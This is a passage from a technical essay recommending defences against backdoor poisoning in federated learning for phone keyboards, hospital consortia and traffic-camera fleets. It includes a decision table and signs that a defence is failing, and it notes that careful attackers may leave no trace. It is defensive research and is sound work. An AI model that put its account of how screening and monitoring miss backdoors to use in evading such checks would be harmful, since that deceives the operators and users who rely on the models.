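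Differential privacy already requires a limit on the size of each phone's update, but under secure aggregation a compromised phone can ignore that limit unless it has to prove that it complied. At RoFL's rate for full proofs, each phone would have to send almost 3 gigabytes per round for a model with ten million weights.

I would therefore move the training into trusted execution environments on the server, as Google has done, and apply the size limit there. The program inside can examine each phone's contribution without showing it to the operator's staff, so it could also run a robust aggregation rule. Daly and colleagues report that one English model took three weeks to train this way instead of two months. In a Japanese model, all 17.8 million uploads contributed equally often, which would remove the advantage of phones that are always available.

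The operator has to choose the defence before collecting any data, because phones encrypt their uploads so that only a fixed list of programs can decrypt them. Google publishes those programs, so attackers can read the defence. A program can load some settings privately when it runs, but it is safer to assume that the attacker knows them.

If the operator can't use such hardware, or doesn't trust it, I would keep secure aggregation and have phones prove that their heavily compressed updates are within a size limit. If attackers could register fake phones cheaply, that limit would not be enough, and the protected program should also screen contributions.

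### Case two: ten hospitals

Hospital systems are at an earlier stage. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) describes a platform, unrelated to the FLIP defence, that connected one institution in the UK with one in Thailand. It used plain averaging and synthetic data, and each site approved the work independently.

Shejwalkar and colleagues think manipulated updates are unlikely in such a group because its members have signed contracts, their systems are professionally maintained, and an attacker would risk prosecution. *FL-APU* (Stricker, 2025) proposes a system for companies that admits only authenticated members and records their decisions.

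These measures discourage a hospital from attacking deliberately, but they do less to stop an intruder or a dishonest employee. Shejwalkar's team argues that an intruder would have to stay in the system for a long time, but a single-shot attack takes only one round, and one compromised hospital is 10% of the group.

For a group of ten hospitals, I would choose FLAME with retraining, using clean records from several of them rather than just one. The hospitals can agree to contribute these records and to let the server see their updates. The closest evidence comes from Fenaux and colleagues' tests with 20 clients, in which FLAME with retraining withstood eight attackers.

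Multi-Metrics with retraining also withstood eight attackers, but it would use updates from only three of ten hospitals in each round. It weights each update by the number of records the client reports, which a malicious client could exaggerate. The consortium should set fixed weights in its agreement, whichever rule it uses.

If the hospitals train on images, hardening is worth adding, since they probably have the computers and labels it needs. It would matter more if privacy rules prevented the server from seeing individual updates. FLAME would then be impossible, and I would combine hardening with secure aggregation and have the hospitals vote on each new model.

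The recommendation would also change if FLAME repeatedly discarded the updates of a hospital with unusual patients. Norm clipping with retraining would keep that hospital's contribution. It failed only when four of 20 clients were malicious, so it might well withstand an attack by one client in ten.

### Case three: a fleet of weak sensors

Mozaffari and colleagues give the example of traffic cameras that train a shared image classifier. This example is hypothetical, so the recommendation for cameras is less certain than those for keyboards and hospitals.

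Sensors are cheap to attack and can't run heavy defences. Mozaffari's team expects many such cameras to belong to botnets already.

One operator often owns all the sensors in a network. It can give each sensor a cryptographic identity at installation, which keeps out fake clients. It can also set up a few well-protected sensors and pay people to label the images those sensors capture, so that the server has clean data.

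I would put nearly all of the defence on the server, which would weight all sensors equally, screen their updates and retrain the model on the clean images. The only defence on the sensors would be stronger weight decay, which adds almost no computation.

If the sensors' data isn't private, the operator should consider collecting it and training centrally, so that attackers can't manipulate updates. If nobody can label images, retraining isn't possible, and the server would have to rely on clipping and screening. If the same sensors return often, FLDetector would at least have a history of their updates to use. Hardening becomes an option if each group of sensors sends its data to a more powerful local computer for training.

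### A decision table

| Condition | What it rules out | What to consider |
|---|---|---|
| The server sees only the sum of the updates | Median, trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME | Client-side training, size proofs, votes by clients |
| The server has no clean data | FLTrust, retraining at the server | Hardening on clients, screening |
| Attackers can replace the client program | Clipping, noise or filters that run only on clients | Size limits at the server, hardening by honest clients |
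| At most about 0.1% of clients could be malicious | Heavy defences, which are hard to justify | Norm clipping, better training settings |
| 10% or more could be malicious | Norm clipping alone | Screening with retraining, hardening |
| Clients are slow or have few labels | FLIP, FedBAP | Server-side defences, weight decay |
| Clients rarely return | FLDetector, SPFL | Defences that treat each round separately |
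| Clients' data differs greatly | Krum, and screening that discards many honest updates | Norm clipping with retraining |

If several rows apply, the operator should look for a defence that none of them rules out.

### Signs that a defence is failing

An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate, and clean accuracy is a poor substitute. A backdoor that affects one ordinary input in 10,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 examples, a model with 90% accuracy can easily score 0.3 points higher or lower by chance.

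Google tested its new Gboard model on groups of 3.5 million phones and compared typing speed and how often people corrected suggestions. These are sensible measures of quality, but a backdoor that affected one rare phrase would hardly change them.

Some warning signs don't require knowing the trigger:

- **Unstable accuracy.** Chen and colleagues recommend tracking how much accuracy varies over time as well as its level. In one of their tests on shopping records, a backdoor reached a high success rate but ordinary accuracy collapsed. Separate figures for each class and group of users make smaller changes easier to see.
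- **A change in what the defence rejects.** If the server suddenly discards or clips many more updates, an attack may have begun. If it has always discarded a large share, or keeps discarding the same hospital's, it may be removing honest clients.
- **An unusually small trigger.** A server with clean images can run a trigger search such as Neural Cleanse on every new version and watch for a class whose smallest patch shrinks sharply.
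- **Matching complaints.** Several unrelated users may report the same strange answer to similar inputs.

Secure aggregation hides individual rejections, and the trigger search works best on triggers that are fixed patches. A careful attacker may leave none of these signs, so their absence doesn't show that the model is clean.

The operator can also attack a separate copy of the system with a trigger it chooses. Because it knows the trigger, it can measure the attack success rate directly. I would repeat the test after every major change to the model or the defence, and include an optimised trigger and an attack that adapts to the defence. If a test attack succeeds, the defence needs work, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that others would succeed.

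An operator that finds a backdoor needs an earlier model to return to. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, recommend keeping model versions and audit logs and preparing for rollback. The latest version before the discovery may also contain the backdoor, which could have been there for weeks.

Google's new system makes it harder to recover from a backdoor. Daly and colleagues describe a training program that releases a model every ten rounds. If it crashes in round 206, it can resume from rounds 200 to 205 but no earlier, because repeating older rounds could reveal more about users' data. If the operator discovered in round 206 that a backdoor had entered in round 150, it could go back to using an older model but couldn't continue training it on the same uploads. The keys to those uploads also expire, after 30 days in the paper's example.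 The operator of such a system should therefore test each model as soon as the program releases it.
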